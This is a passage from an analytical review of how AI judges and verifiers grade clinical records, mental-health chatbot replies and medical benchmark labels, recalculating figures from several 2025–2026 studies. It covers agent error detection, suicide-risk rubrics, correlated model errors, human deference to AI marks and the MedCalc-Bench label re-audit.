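| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
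| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never submitted | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

Together, the three methods caught every error. The grader and the checker were enough without the judges, because the grader missed only the 38 skipped laboratory checks, and the checker has a rule for those. But a hospital has no answer key, so it couldn't use the grader. The checker and a majority of judges together caught 97%. The dozen or so errors that escaped both must all be misreported values, because the table shows that one or the other caught every error of every other type.

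The judges' false alarm rate depended mostly on how much of each run they were shown. Shown only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. Adding the agent's actions lowered the rate to about 40%, and adding the record system's replies as well lowered it to between 6% and 8%. Individual judges ranged from 1% to 14% when shown everything. The grader and the checker raised no false alarms on these runs, but only because Ghafouri had selected runs that both passed.

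Ghafouri also reports paired discrimination, but defines it as the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their correct originals flagged. Chance is therefore 0, not 0.5. For yes-or-no verdicts, the two versions are related by a simple formula:

Fox's measure = 0.5 + (Ghafouri's measure)/2

With the full record, the judges scored 0.75 on Ghafouri's scale, or about 0.88 on Fox's. They seem much better at noticing missing steps than the judges of clinical notes were at noticing missing facts. One likely reason is that an order with no laboratory result before it gives the judge specific evidence of a missing step. The tasks are also short, and their requirements are fairly clear.

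But the 95% for skipped laboratory checks makes performance look better than it was. Individual judges also averaged 95% on these errors, but their paired discrimination was at most 0.74. They must therefore have flagged at least 21% of the correct originals, in which the agent had done the check, even though their overall false-alarm rate was low.

Misreported values were the hardest errors to catch. The average judge caught 49% of them, and a majority vote caught only 35%. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a faulty run. Nine of the explanations mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record, so those judges had detected the error but not treated it as a reason to flag the run.

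Finally, Ghafouri ran the checker on the 587 unmodified runs that the benchmark's grader had passed. It flagged nine (1.5%). In each, the agent had correctly placed no order but had never retrieved the laboratory result that would justify the decision, so the grader had given credit for a lucky guess. The true number of such mistakes could be higher, because the checker finds only those its rules describe.

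### Re-checking negative findings

A second pass can recover missed facts only if it re-examines negative verdicts. Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026) did this in *VERGE* with a system that reads clinical notes for possible signs of colorectal cancer in younger adults. It looks for six symptoms, such as rectal bleeding, and for a family history of the disease.

The first pass, by a small Llama model, labels each finding yes or no. For a yes, the verifier checks that the quoted evidence is in the note and supports the finding. For a no, it searches the note for related terms and checks whether any passage shows that the patient currently has the symptom, so "denies rectal bleeding" doesn't count. If the verifier rejects a label, another step processes the note again and proposes a new one, which goes back to the verifier. This can continue for five rounds before the system refers the case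 to a person.

Hooman and colleagues tested the system on 4,033 labels that one clinician assigned. The verifier sent back 367 verdicts, including 189 negatives for which it found apparent evidence. The paper presents these 189 cases as recovered evidence but doesn't report how many of the resulting changes were right. Overall precision rose from 76.4% to 84.9%, while sensitivity changed little, from 70.5% to 70.2%.

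The published totals allow a rough answer. The clinician found 702 true cases. The first pass identified 495 of them and the full system 493, so the system lost two more true cases than it gained. It also made 98 label changes that were right and 35 that were wrong. Let a be the number of correct changes from no to yes, b the wrong changes from no to yes, and d the wrong changes from yes to no. Then:

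d = a + 2 and b + d = 35, so a + b = 33

Re-checking therefore changed only 33 of the 189 negatives to a yes. The results for each symptom imply that between 6 and 29 of those 33 changes were right. The first pass had missed 207 true cases, so re-checking recovered between 3% and 14% of them. Nearly all the improvement came from removing false alarms.

In a further experiment, Hooman and colleagues re-checked the 571 negative verdicts with the lowest first-pass confidence. Of these, 53 were real misses, about a quarter of all the misses that remained. The extra review recovered five of the 53 and added 35 false alarms.

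## Checking a model judge of mental-health chatbots against fixed rules

A chatbot's reply to someone who may be suicidal can be unsafe because of what it leaves out, such as a crisis line number. Unlike in the grading of clinical notes, the omissions to look for are known in advance. The grader must also spot harmful content and decide how much risk the user's words suggest, because a reply that suits someone who had a bad day at work may not suit someone with a suicide plan. Here, an undeserved credit means passing an unsafe reply, and a false alarm means flagging a safe one.

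### A judge that was too lenient

Spring Health, a US mental-health company, developed VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. One model plays a user, the chatbot under test replies, and a model judge grades the whole conversation on five dimensions. These include whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it directly and guided the user towards human help.

*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) compared an early version of the judge with 15 licensed clinicians. The judge gave the top rating, "best practice", 88% of the time, and the clinicians 46%. The clinicians rated 7% of the behaviour "actively damaging", a rating the judge never used. In 143 cases, or 74% of all mismatches, the judge rated the behaviour best practice where a clinician rated it a missed opportunity or neutral.

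The match rates alone would not have shown this leniency, because even a judge that rated everything "best practice" would have matched the clinicians 46% of the time. The actual judge gave the same rating as a clinician 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the dimension, while two clinicians gave the same rating 36% to 48% of the time. By this measure, the judge seemed to agree with clinicians at least as well as they agreed with each other.

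### One question at a time

The early judge received the whole rubric and the conversation in one prompt and returned its ratings, so developers could not tell what had caused a low one. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that asks up to 35 narrow questions, most of them yes or no. Each asks about one fault, such as failing to give a crisis line. The judge checks for the most serious faults in each dimension first. The first "yes" sets the rating for that dimension and the judge moves on to the next, so it can give "best practice" only after ruling out every fault on the list. Developers can see which question caused a low rating, but not whether the conversation also had faults later on that dimension's list.

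Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested this approach on 90 simulated conversations. Three of six clinicians rated each conversation, using the same items as the judge. The judge in the main analysis was GPT-4o.

| Share of ratings | 2025 judge | 2025 clinicians | 2026 judge | 2026 clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 88% | 46% | 27.8% | 30.7% |
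| Worst rating | 0% | 7% | 21.8% | 23.9% |

The judge was no longer lenient overall, since its ratings were harsher than the clinicians' majority rating as often as they were milder (6.6% each). Its agreement with that majority was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Three other judge models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. But the four judges still missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that most clinicians gave the worst rating.

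The clinicians' agreement with each other improved just as much. Two clinicians gave the same rating 43% of the time in the first study and 83% in the second, and the judge also matched individual clinicians 83% of the time. Belli and colleagues attribute the improvement to the sequence of questions. That is plausible, but the second study also had new conversations, a revised rubric and better-trained raters, and nobody had the same people score the same conversations using both methods. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, so their agreement may partly reflect shared habits.

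A drawback of the sequence is that a different answer to one serious question can move a rating from one end of the scale to the other. As a result, when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between the best and worst ratings (27.5% of disagreements).

Narrow questions help most when the answer is plain in the text. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) had three models answer seven yes-or-no questions about replies to users with psychosis. The best judge matched the human ratings perfectly (kappa 1.00) on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help. But the majority vote of the three models had a kappa of only 0.34 on whether the reply encouraged or embellished a delusion. The human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training.

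### Sixteen facts and four checks

If a question has a plain enough answer, a fixed rule can take over part of the judging. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a system in which a model only reports facts and fixed rules produce the verdict. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled the four checks:

- If the message signals a crisis or the conversation is about self-harm, the reply must contain 988 (the US suicide and crisis line) or 911.
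- If the user's condition seems moderately serious or worse, the reply must suggest seeing a licensed professional.
- The reply must not give a dose or instructions for a medication it names.
- In a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not affirm the behaviour or give a numeric target, such as a number of calories.

The rules use sixteen facts. Seven describe the user's message: four possible crisis signals, the levels of distress and impairment, and the topic. Nine describe the reply, including whether it names a medication or suggests seeing a professional. Llama-3.3-70B supplies fifteen of the facts, and a text search for "988" or "911" supplies the other. Most of the facts therefore depend on how a model interprets the conversation, whereas Ghafouri's checker for clinical agents could read the agents' actions from a log.

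The rules then combine the facts. Severity is "crisis" if any of the four crisis signals is present. Otherwise it is the higher of the distress and impairment levels. The first check works like this:

crisis-resource alarm = (severity is crisis OR topic is self-harm) AND the reply contains neither 988 nor 911

Suppose a user describes cutting themselves but says they don't want to die. The chatbot responds kindly and recommends a therapist but doesn't give a crisis line number. Because the topic is self-harm and the number is missing, the rules raise an alarm and replace the reply with a fallback message. The reply would have passed this check if it had included 988.

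When the model can't determine a fact, the system assumes the more cautious value, for example by counting an uncertain crisis signal as present. Lyu and colleagues used a solver, a program that proves logical statements, to show that the rules have seven intended properties. The proof guarantees that the rules behave as designed, but the verdict can still be wrong if the model gets a fact wrong.

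### Cancelling one type of false alarm

Lyu and colleagues compared these rules with a judge on 294 conversations, each with one message and one reply. The judge was the same Llama model with the same rule text, but it decided on the four checks and the final outcome in a single pass, without the result of the text search. The possible outcomes were to pass the reply, add a referral or block the reply.

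| Judge's verdicts | Same outcome as the rules |
|---|---|
| As the judge gave them | 104 of 294 (35.4%) |
| Outcome recalculated from the judge's answers on the four checks | 115 (39.1%) |
| Crisis-resource alarms also cancelled where the reply contains 988 or 911 | at most 122 (41.5%) |

The first gain came from applying the fact-based system's decision rules to the judge's four answers. The judge had sometimes chosen an outcome that did not follow from its own answers.

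The last row shows a second pass over one type of flag. Of the 65 replies that contained 988 or 911, the judge flagged 55 for lacking a crisis resource. These flags were false alarms, because the rule requires only that the number be present. When Lyu and colleagues used the same model in its fact-reporting role to check these 55 replies for a recognised resource, it found one in 54, so it could find the number but did not use it correctly when judging.

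A text search for 988 can remove all 55 false alarms without removing a correct one, because a reply that contains the number cannot break this rule. Few second checks are this safe, but this one is safe only by the rule's own definition. A reply that discouraged the user from calling 988 would also pass the search, and the number is of little use to someone outside the United States.

### Why most disagreement remained

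Cancelling 55 false alarms made only about seven more of the judge's outcomes agree with the rules, because the outcome depends on all four checks. After a crisis-resource alarm is cancelled, the judge and the rules may still disagree about a referral or about reinforcing harmful behaviour. They agreed on 95.2% of conversations for the medication check, but only 63.9% for reinforcement, 48.6% for crisis resources and 42.2% for referrals.

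Even on crisis resources, the 55 alarms were only about a third of the disagreements. In another 36 conversations, the judge raised no alarm, and the rules raised one only because the model had labeled the topic as self-harm. A text search can't settle these disagreements because they depend on whether the conversation was about self-harm.

The judge also raised 106 alarms about reinforcing harmful behaviour. The study's first author examined 20 of them and found 19 unfounded, because the replies neither affirmed the behaviour nor gave a numeric target. These alarms fell to 35 when the judge was allowed to explain its reasoning. But it still flagged 54 replies that contained a crisis number, and agreement on final outcomes was only 41.2%.

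### The judge had fewer false alarms

Agreement with the rules doesn't show that a verdict is right, because the rules can also be wrong. Clinicians had labeled 94 of the messages, so their labels could serve as a comparison for the crisis-resource check. By those labels, 13 replies lacked a crisis number they needed and the other 81 did not.

| | Judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among the 81 acceptable replies | 23 (28.4%) | 39 (48.1%) |
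| Misses among the 13 faulty replies | 2 | 2 |
| Precision | 32% | 22% |
| Replies blocked in a separate sample of 50 mostly harmless messages | 4 | 22 |

The judge raised fewer false alarms, and the two methods missed the same number of faulty replies. If any of the judge's 23 false alarms were on replies containing 988 or 911, the text search would remove those too and widen the judge's lead. The judge followed by the text search may therefore be the best of the options studied for this check.

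The rules raised more false alarms largely because of the facts they received. The model flagged crisis signals more often than the clinicians did, and treating uncertainty cautiously added further false alarms. Lyu and colleagues saw the same problem on 500 prompts that sound risky but were classified as harmless by most of a panel of safety models. Revising the rules and the fact questions raised the number of blocked replies from 30 to 80. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one outcome, so most of the increase came from the reworded questions. In 56 of the 80 blocks, the model had left the question about acute distress undecided.

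The main advantage of fixed rules is being able to trace a mistake in this way. Even so, the system was not ready to use. Only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged, and most of the others received an added referral.

### The same mistake every time

The judge gave identical verdicts in three repeated runs with randomness turned off, including the 55 false alarms about crisis numbers. Its consistency is therefore not evidence that it was correct, and taking a vote over those runs would not have changed any verdict. With more randomness, 30 of the judge's 294 outcomes varied between runs, compared with 37 for the rules, which also relied on facts from the model.

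Meta released the judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, in December 2024, nearly two years before the study appeared. A current model might not mark a reply as missing a crisis number when the reply includes one. The study shows that a judge can make this mistake consistently, but the 35.4% agreement it reports is a poor guide to how newer judges would perform.

### When clinicians disagree

People without clinical training can see whether a reply contains "988", but deciding whether the user's message called for it is harder. For 80 of the 94 messages, Lyu's two clinicians agreed on whether the crisis-resource check was relevant (kappa = 0.59). They differed on at least one label, such as severity, for 52 messages, and the more experienced clinician's label became the reference. Using the other clinician's labels instead raised the number of faulty replies from 13 to 18 and lowered the judge's misses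 from two to one. The judge still had fewer false alarms than the rules.

The clinicians disagreed about whether self-injury without suicidal intent should require a crisis number, and one of them decided in writing that it should. With the final set of facts, that decision changes 42 of the 294 outcomes. A judge that raises no alarm in those cases is wrong only if one accepts that clinician's decision.

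Experts can disagree far more than this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the replies a 2 on whether the chatbot was clear about its limits, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that one of the other psychiatrists scored 4, the strict one scored 163 as 2, and averaging those scores gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

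VERA-MH's rubric settles this dispute by treating a missing reminder as a minor fault. Raters can then agree that the reminder is missing even if they would have weighed it differently. High agreement under such a rubric shows that people and models can apply the same standard, but other clinicians might still reject that standard.

Disagreement among physicians also limits how well a judge's accuracy can be measured. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (first titled "Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution"), Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) tested nine judges on MedQADE, a set of German short-answer examination questions. Ten physicians marked answers right or wrong, with an average kappa of 0.61 between pairs. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.71 for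 an individual physician and the consensus of the other nine. At this level of agreement, when a judge differs from the consensus, the consensus may be wrong.

Four of the five models that judged their own answers rated them 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other model families did. This is a reason to choose a verifier from a different family.

Physicians and judges could also decline to give a verdict. The typical physician declined for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The two judges closest to the physicians each gave 19,000 verdicts and never declined. A workflow that sent answers to a physician only when the judge declined would therefore catch none of these two judges' mistakes.

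Lyu's system has the opposite problem. If it sent every conversation with an undetermined fact to a person, it would refer 42 of the 294 conversations in the main sample but 431 of the 500 risky-sounding prompts. Neither study tested whether the cases a model is unsure about are the ones it gets wrong.

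## When the second check follows the first

When a model seems unsure about a grade, having it look again costs less than calling a clinician. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) tested this on medical literature in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, and researchers start by screening titles and abstracts to decide which papers to read in full. Screening is much like clinical grading, because the model reads a text and gives a yes-or-no verdict on it.

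### A second reading that changed nothing

GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, screened 6,932 papers for eight reviews of drug classes. For each paper it gave a decision, a confidence level (high, medium or low) and a short reason. A program triggered a second reading if the confidence was medium or low, or if the reason contained a hedging word such as "might" or "unclear". On average, 22.2% of the papers in a review got a second reading, or about 1,570 papers in all, and none of the decisions changed.

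The second prompt contained the title and abstract again, the model's earlier confidence and a request to reconsider. The only new information was a label (include, exclude or maybe) and confidence scores from a separate classifier trained on other papers from the same review. The prompt template did not include the model's earlier decision or the reason for it.

Rahgozar and Mortezaagha suggest that the model anchored on its first answer. That could happen only if the program sent the earlier exchange along with the second request. If it didn't, the simpler explanation is that the same model, with randomness turned off, processed the same abstract and produced the same conclusion.

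The model also had little evidence that could change its grades on the second check. Papers that the classifier labelled "maybe" were only about one and a half times as likely as the average paper to belong in the review. The model never received the reviews' inclusion criteria. Its instructions gave the drug class, the number of papers and how many of them the original reviewers had included. As a result, it passed far too many papers. In the review of ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, only 2.5% of the papers it passed were relevant. The second check could have corrected many of these passes, but the model had no better standard for judging them than it had the first time.

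If the second reading changed no decisions, sensitivity should be identical with one reading or two, but it was 0.91 with one and 0.90 with two. Precision should not have changed either, yet it was higher with two readings in all eight reviews, rising from 23.0% to 27.8% in the review on urinary incontinence. Re-reading a fifth of the papers should also have added nearly 100 tokens per paper, but the two-reading method used 323 and the single reading 324.

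One possible cause is the program's store of past responses, which files each response under the paper, the test condition, the classifier's label and the model's name. As described, these details don't distinguish a first reading from a second, so the program may have returned the first answer instead of querying the model again. That would explain the exact zero and the unchanged cost, but not the higher precision. The code and responses are public, so someone could check this.

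Until then, the paper's claim that this result rules out a whole class of designs is too strong. The result also covers only a model re-reading its own work. In the cardiology study, a different model left over a third of the verifier's flags unconfirmed.

### Shared errors between models

A verifier that sees an earlier score is less independent. In 192,000 evaluations, Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*) found that a judge's rating moved towards a previous score when that score was in its context. They explain that even if the question doesn't include the score, it can reach the judge as a tag on a revised draft or a label from an earlier stage.

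Even if developers hide the first model's score from the second, both models can make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger comparison of 349 models, mostly on questions with ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Some of this overlap probably arises because one wrong option is more tempting than the others.

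Using another company's model for the second pass may help less than expected. In the 71-model comparison, two models from the same company matched on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. Accuracy had a larger effect. The more accurate two models were, the more their wrong answers matched. Using more accurate models for both passes should therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

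On yes-or-no items, two wrong graders always give the same answer, so what matters is how often both are wrong. The panel of nine judges tested by Kohli gives a rough idea. On one set of 1,000 items, each judge was wrong about 32% of the time, and the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. With an error rate e and a correlation r, the chance that a second judge is wrong when the first one is wrong is:

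e + r(1 − e) = 0.32 + 0.39 × 0.68 ≈ 0.59

If their errors were independent, it would be 0.32. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The items were language puzzles with three possible labels, and people disagree on many of them, so the judges' errors could overlap less on a clear clinical checklist.

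### Radiologists who read the judge's reasons

People who review a model's grades can also end up following them. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had three chatbots answer 2,000 simulated patient questions about radiology reports, with and without details such as the patient's age and insurance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the 12,000 answers from 1 (a clinically significant error) to 3 (accurate and complete). Three radiologists then scored a random 1,200 of them in a blind review. Afterward, they settled disagreements with a senior radiologist, and this time they could see Gemini's scores and reasoning.

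On the 65 answers the radiologists had disagreed about with one another, their agreement (Gwet's AC1) rose from 0.126 to 0.846 after they read the judge's reasoning. Shin and colleagues report that the panel adopted the judge's scoring in 90.2% of these cases and overruled it in six (9.8%). Those percentages fit a total of 61 cases (55 and 6), which leaves out four of the 65. The radiologists lowered their scores in ten of the 65.

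At least one of these changes was clearly right. A chatbot had told a patient that there were "no serious fractures", although the report listed four broken ribs. The three radiologists had scored the answer 2, 3 and 3, and all changed their scores to 1 after reading the judge's reasoning. Anyone can confirm the chatbot's mistake by reading the report.

But the study can't show whether radiologists changed their scores because they had checked the judge's argument against the report or because it sounded authoritative. No comparison panel discussed the same answers without the judge's reasoning, and none received reasoning that was deliberately wrong. Agreement would probably have risen anyway, because these answers had the most initial disagreement and the panel's job was to reach a consensus. A better test would withhold the reasoning for a random half of the disputed answers and include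 some false arguments for the other half. In the study of student examinations, Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding both earlier scores from their experts.

The radiologists did not always follow the judge. The final scores differed from the judge's on 114 of the 1,200 answers, and at most ten of those could have been among the 65 disputed ones. On the rest, the radiologists had agreed with one another, and their score became the final one.

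Shin and colleagues report that the judge agreed with the final scores 90.5% of the time. If the panel had ruled against it in all 55 cases where it adopted the judge's score, agreement would have been about 86%. Neither figure is strong evidence of the judge's accuracy, because 97% of the answers had a final score of 3, and a judge that gave every answer a 3 would have agreed more often. Gemini gave 121 answers a 1 or a 2, but only 22 of them were faulty according to the final scores, a precision of 18%. The radiologists may have marked down as many as ten of those 22 after reading the judge's reasoning. Deference could therefore greatly affect the measured precision but barely change overall agreement.

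### Teachers shown a wrong mark

Deference is easier to detect when researchers know the right mark and supply a wrong one. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this in a randomised experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some and 2 for others. The researchers also randomly attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI system.

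When the suggested mark was too low, teachers' own marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.39 points if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they thought it came from an AI. When the suggested mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap by 22% for low suggestions. That figure comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points, but the averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. Adjusting for differences between teachers shouldn't change the result of a randomised experiment this much, so the smaller figure seems safer.

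The teachers rated the AI well below the human colleague, but those who considered it capable were less likely to correct its harsh marks. Younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred to it most.

This matters for clinical examinations because several of the models tested there marked more harshly than the faculty, and these teachers corrected harsh marks least. But the teachers were completing an online survey about school exercises, and their answers affected no real student, so the effect on clinical examiners could be larger or smaller.

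The experiment also doesn't measure the full effect of seeing a mark, because every teacher saw one. Even teachers who thought the 5 came from a colleague gave final marks well below the fair 8, even though the correct answers were already labelled for them. Seeing the 5 probably lowered their marks, but only a comparison with a group that saw no suggested mark could confirm this.

### Reading comments or finding evidence

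Hiding the first pass from reviewers can make them miss errors that its comments would have pointed out. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers did the first pass, marking each section of an answer that contained a factual error. GPT-5 then checked the sections separately.

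Adjudication covered 834 of the sections. The annotators had disagreed about 402 of them, and only GPT-5 had flagged another 389. The researchers had tried to plant an error in 35 more, but neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had reported one. Medical experts and fact-checkers each ruled on all 834.

| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Sections with an error | 692 | 596 |
| Sections without an error | 120 | 172 |
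| Sections on which two adjudicators of the same type disagreed | 22 | 66 |
| Sensitivity of an individual annotator | 21% | 20% |
| Sensitivity of GPT-5 | 71% | 80% |

By either standard, an annotator found only about one error in five. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the annotators, because the adjudicators also counted faulty citations and missing information, which the annotators' instructions did not cover. But many of the missed errors were serious. The medical experts reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgements, which they made before reading any comments.

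Another dataset, MedExpert, had similar gaps. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the dataset's original annotators had passed, and medical experts found errors in 51 of them. Some of these errors may have been too minor or too far from medicine for the original annotators to count.

The adjudicators were medical experts and fact-checkers. The medical experts first judged a section on their own, then read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5 and could revise their view. The fact-checkers also read the comments, but they had to find published evidence and say whether it supported the section.

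The comments had a large effect on the medical experts, who reported an error in 65% of judgements before reading them and 85% afterwards. The share could not fall, because Cecil and Freedman counted a section as faulty if the expert saw an error at either stage.

In 12% of judgements, the medical experts first said they needed to do more research. After reading the comments, they decided that all but two of these sections contained an error. The fact-checkers said they needed research in 35% of judgements, and in about a quarter of those, the evidence they found showed no error. This suggests that some medical experts accepted a comment when a search would have shown no error. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two groups were unsure about different sections, and a doctor may recognise a mistake that published sources don't settle. Cecil and Freedman also warn that a compelling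 but incorrect comment could have undue influence.

The medical experts and fact-checkers gave the same verdict about 73% of the time. When they differed, the medical experts reported an error about twice as often as the fact-checkers did.

The choice of reference standard can greatly change a verifier's measured performance. The annotators all agreed on 1,339 sections and had found only six errors in them. Measured against their labels, GPT-5's precision was 2%. When the adjudicators' rulings were added, it was 90%, but that figure is biased in GPT-5's favor because the adjudicators had reviewed GPT-5's own flags and could see its comments. In new runs, GPT-5 also flagged sections that nobody had adjudicated, and its precision was 81% to 82%. This may be too low, since some of the new flags counted as false alarms could be real errors that everyone had missed.

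## How corrections are recorded

A final grade doesn't show whether anyone changed it, or whether the change was right. Suppose a model grades five items from a student's interview, and a verifier re-judges the two verdicts the model was least confident in. This invented table includes a column for what the student really asked about, which no school would have.

| Item | Student asked? | First pass | Did the verifier look? | Final verdict |
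|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the pain began | Yes | Credit | No | Credit |
| Allergies | No | Credit | Yes | No credit |
| Whether the pain spreads | Yes | Credit | Yes | No credit |
| Smoking | No | Credit | No | Credit |
| Current medicines | Yes | Credit | No | Credit |

The final score of 3 out of 5 is what the student deserves, but two of the five verdicts are wrong. The verifier correctly withdrew the credit for allergies, but it also withdrew deserved credit for asking whether the pain spreads and did not check the undeserved credit for smoking. These two mistakes cancel out, so an expert who compared only total scores would find perfect agreement. The student's feedback would still list a question the student asked as missed and leave out one the student forgot.

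### What a correction record needs

A reader needs both the first verdict and the final one to find the mistake about spreading pain. Without the first verdict, a wrong correction looks the same as an error in the original grading. The reader also needs the verifier's reason and the evidence for it, such as the lines of the transcript where the question should have been. The reader can check those lines in seconds, but would have to go through the whole interview to check an unexplained "no credit".

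The record should name the person or model that made the change. If it was a model, the record should also give the version and prompt, since changing only the instruction reversed most of the verdicts from Fox's panel.

The information the verifier had also matters, because a verifier with only a transcript can't assess a gesture, and one that saw the first verdict may just have followed it.

Finally, the record has to separate verdicts that the verifier confirmed from those it never examined. In the table, the unchecked credits for smoking and medicines look the same as checked ones. The record should also show whether anyone re-marked a sample of the unexamined items, which nobody did in Kim's radiology study. Masimov published the cardiology study's human labels alongside both models' verdicts, so readers can calculate the effect of filters that the researchers never tried.

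### Re-auditing MedCalc-Bench

A wrong label in a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, affects the score of every model tested on it. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as a measure of kidney function. It has 1,047 test questions and 10,053 training questions, covering 55 calculators. GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values from each note, and scripts did the arithmetic. *MedCalc-Bench* describes the test questions as manually reviewed, but that description doesn't include what the reviewers changed.

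Each label came with the extracted values and a worked explanation, which made mistakes traceable. One label gives a patient's albumin-corrected anion gap, a measure used to investigate acid in the blood, as −2.75. The extracted values include a physiologically impossible albumin level of 17.1 g/dL. That number is the patient's haemoglobin, and the note contains no albumin result. The arithmetic was correct, so someone with only the final number would have struggled to find the cause.

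Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, re-audited the test labels in three stages, the first two between June and October 2025:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, checked each label against the note, the extracted values and the scoring rule. It did this five times per label, and the researchers flagged a label if at least four runs called it wrong. This flagged 279 labels (26.6%).
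2. The same model then calculated each answer afresh from only the note and the question, using web search and a code tool. It could also answer that the score was impossible to calculate. In most cases at least four of five runs had to agree, which produced new labels for 887 questions. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 said that no answer was possible.
3. Three physicians on the research team worked out answers to 50 of the questions on which the old and new labels disagreed. One physician handled each question, without seeing either label.

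The second stage found 286 mismatches, or 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the labels are probably wrong or impossible to compute. That is a reasonable estimate but not a minimum, because it treats every mismatch as a fault in the original label. The physicians agreed with the original label on 10 of the 50 questions. At that rate, about 57 of the 286 original labels would be right and 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set.

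The other 761 labels could contain enough errors to push the total back above 27%. For 160 of them, Gemini's runs didn't agree well enough to produce a new label. For the remaining 601, the old and new labels matched, but no physician checked whether both were wrong. An appendix to the paper wrongly counts all 761 as matches, even though 160 have no new label to compare.

Ye and colleagues also find it reassuring that the first two stages gave similar totals, 26.6% and 27.3%. But both totals came from the same model, and the two lists of questions behind them could, in principle, have no question in common.

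### What 50 cases can support

The recomputed labels matched the physicians' answers on 37 of the 50 questions (74%), and the original labels matched them on 10 (20%). The 95% confidence intervals, 60–84% and 11–33%, do not overlap, so where the two labels differ sharply, the new one is much more likely to be right.

This result doesn't justify replacing every old label automatically, since 13 of the 50 new labels were wrong by the physicians' standard. The sample is weak evidence of the whole set's accuracy because the researchers drew it from a list ranked by the size of the disagreement and included no questions on which the labels agreed. Each question had only one physician, so the sample can't show how often two physicians would have given different answers.

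The two totals also don't show how many correct labels the recomputation made wrong, which could be anywhere from none to ten. The comparison allowed a difference of one point on small whole-number scores, so an old label of 4 and a new label of 5 could both match a physician's 4. The recomputation made none wrong if the new labels also matched on all ten questions that the original had right, and all ten wrong if they matched on none of them, in which case the other three wrong new labels replaced labels that were already wrong. Ye and colleagues released the results for each question, so anyone can count how many correct labels were lost.

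Some questions have more than one defensible answer. Many notes cover weeks of a patient's care, but the question doesn't specify which day to score. Other questions depend on which guideline applies. Older US guidance converted daily methadone doses above 60 mg to a morphine equivalent by multiplying by 12, while current guidance multiplies by 4.7. An 80 mg dose therefore converts to 960 mg of morphine under the older rule and 376 mg under the current one. The record of a correction should also name the rule used, because "corrected from 960 to 376" alone makes an update look like a fixed mistake.

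### What the old labels did to models

Ye and colleagues graded four leading models from early 2026 on the 887 questions. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones.

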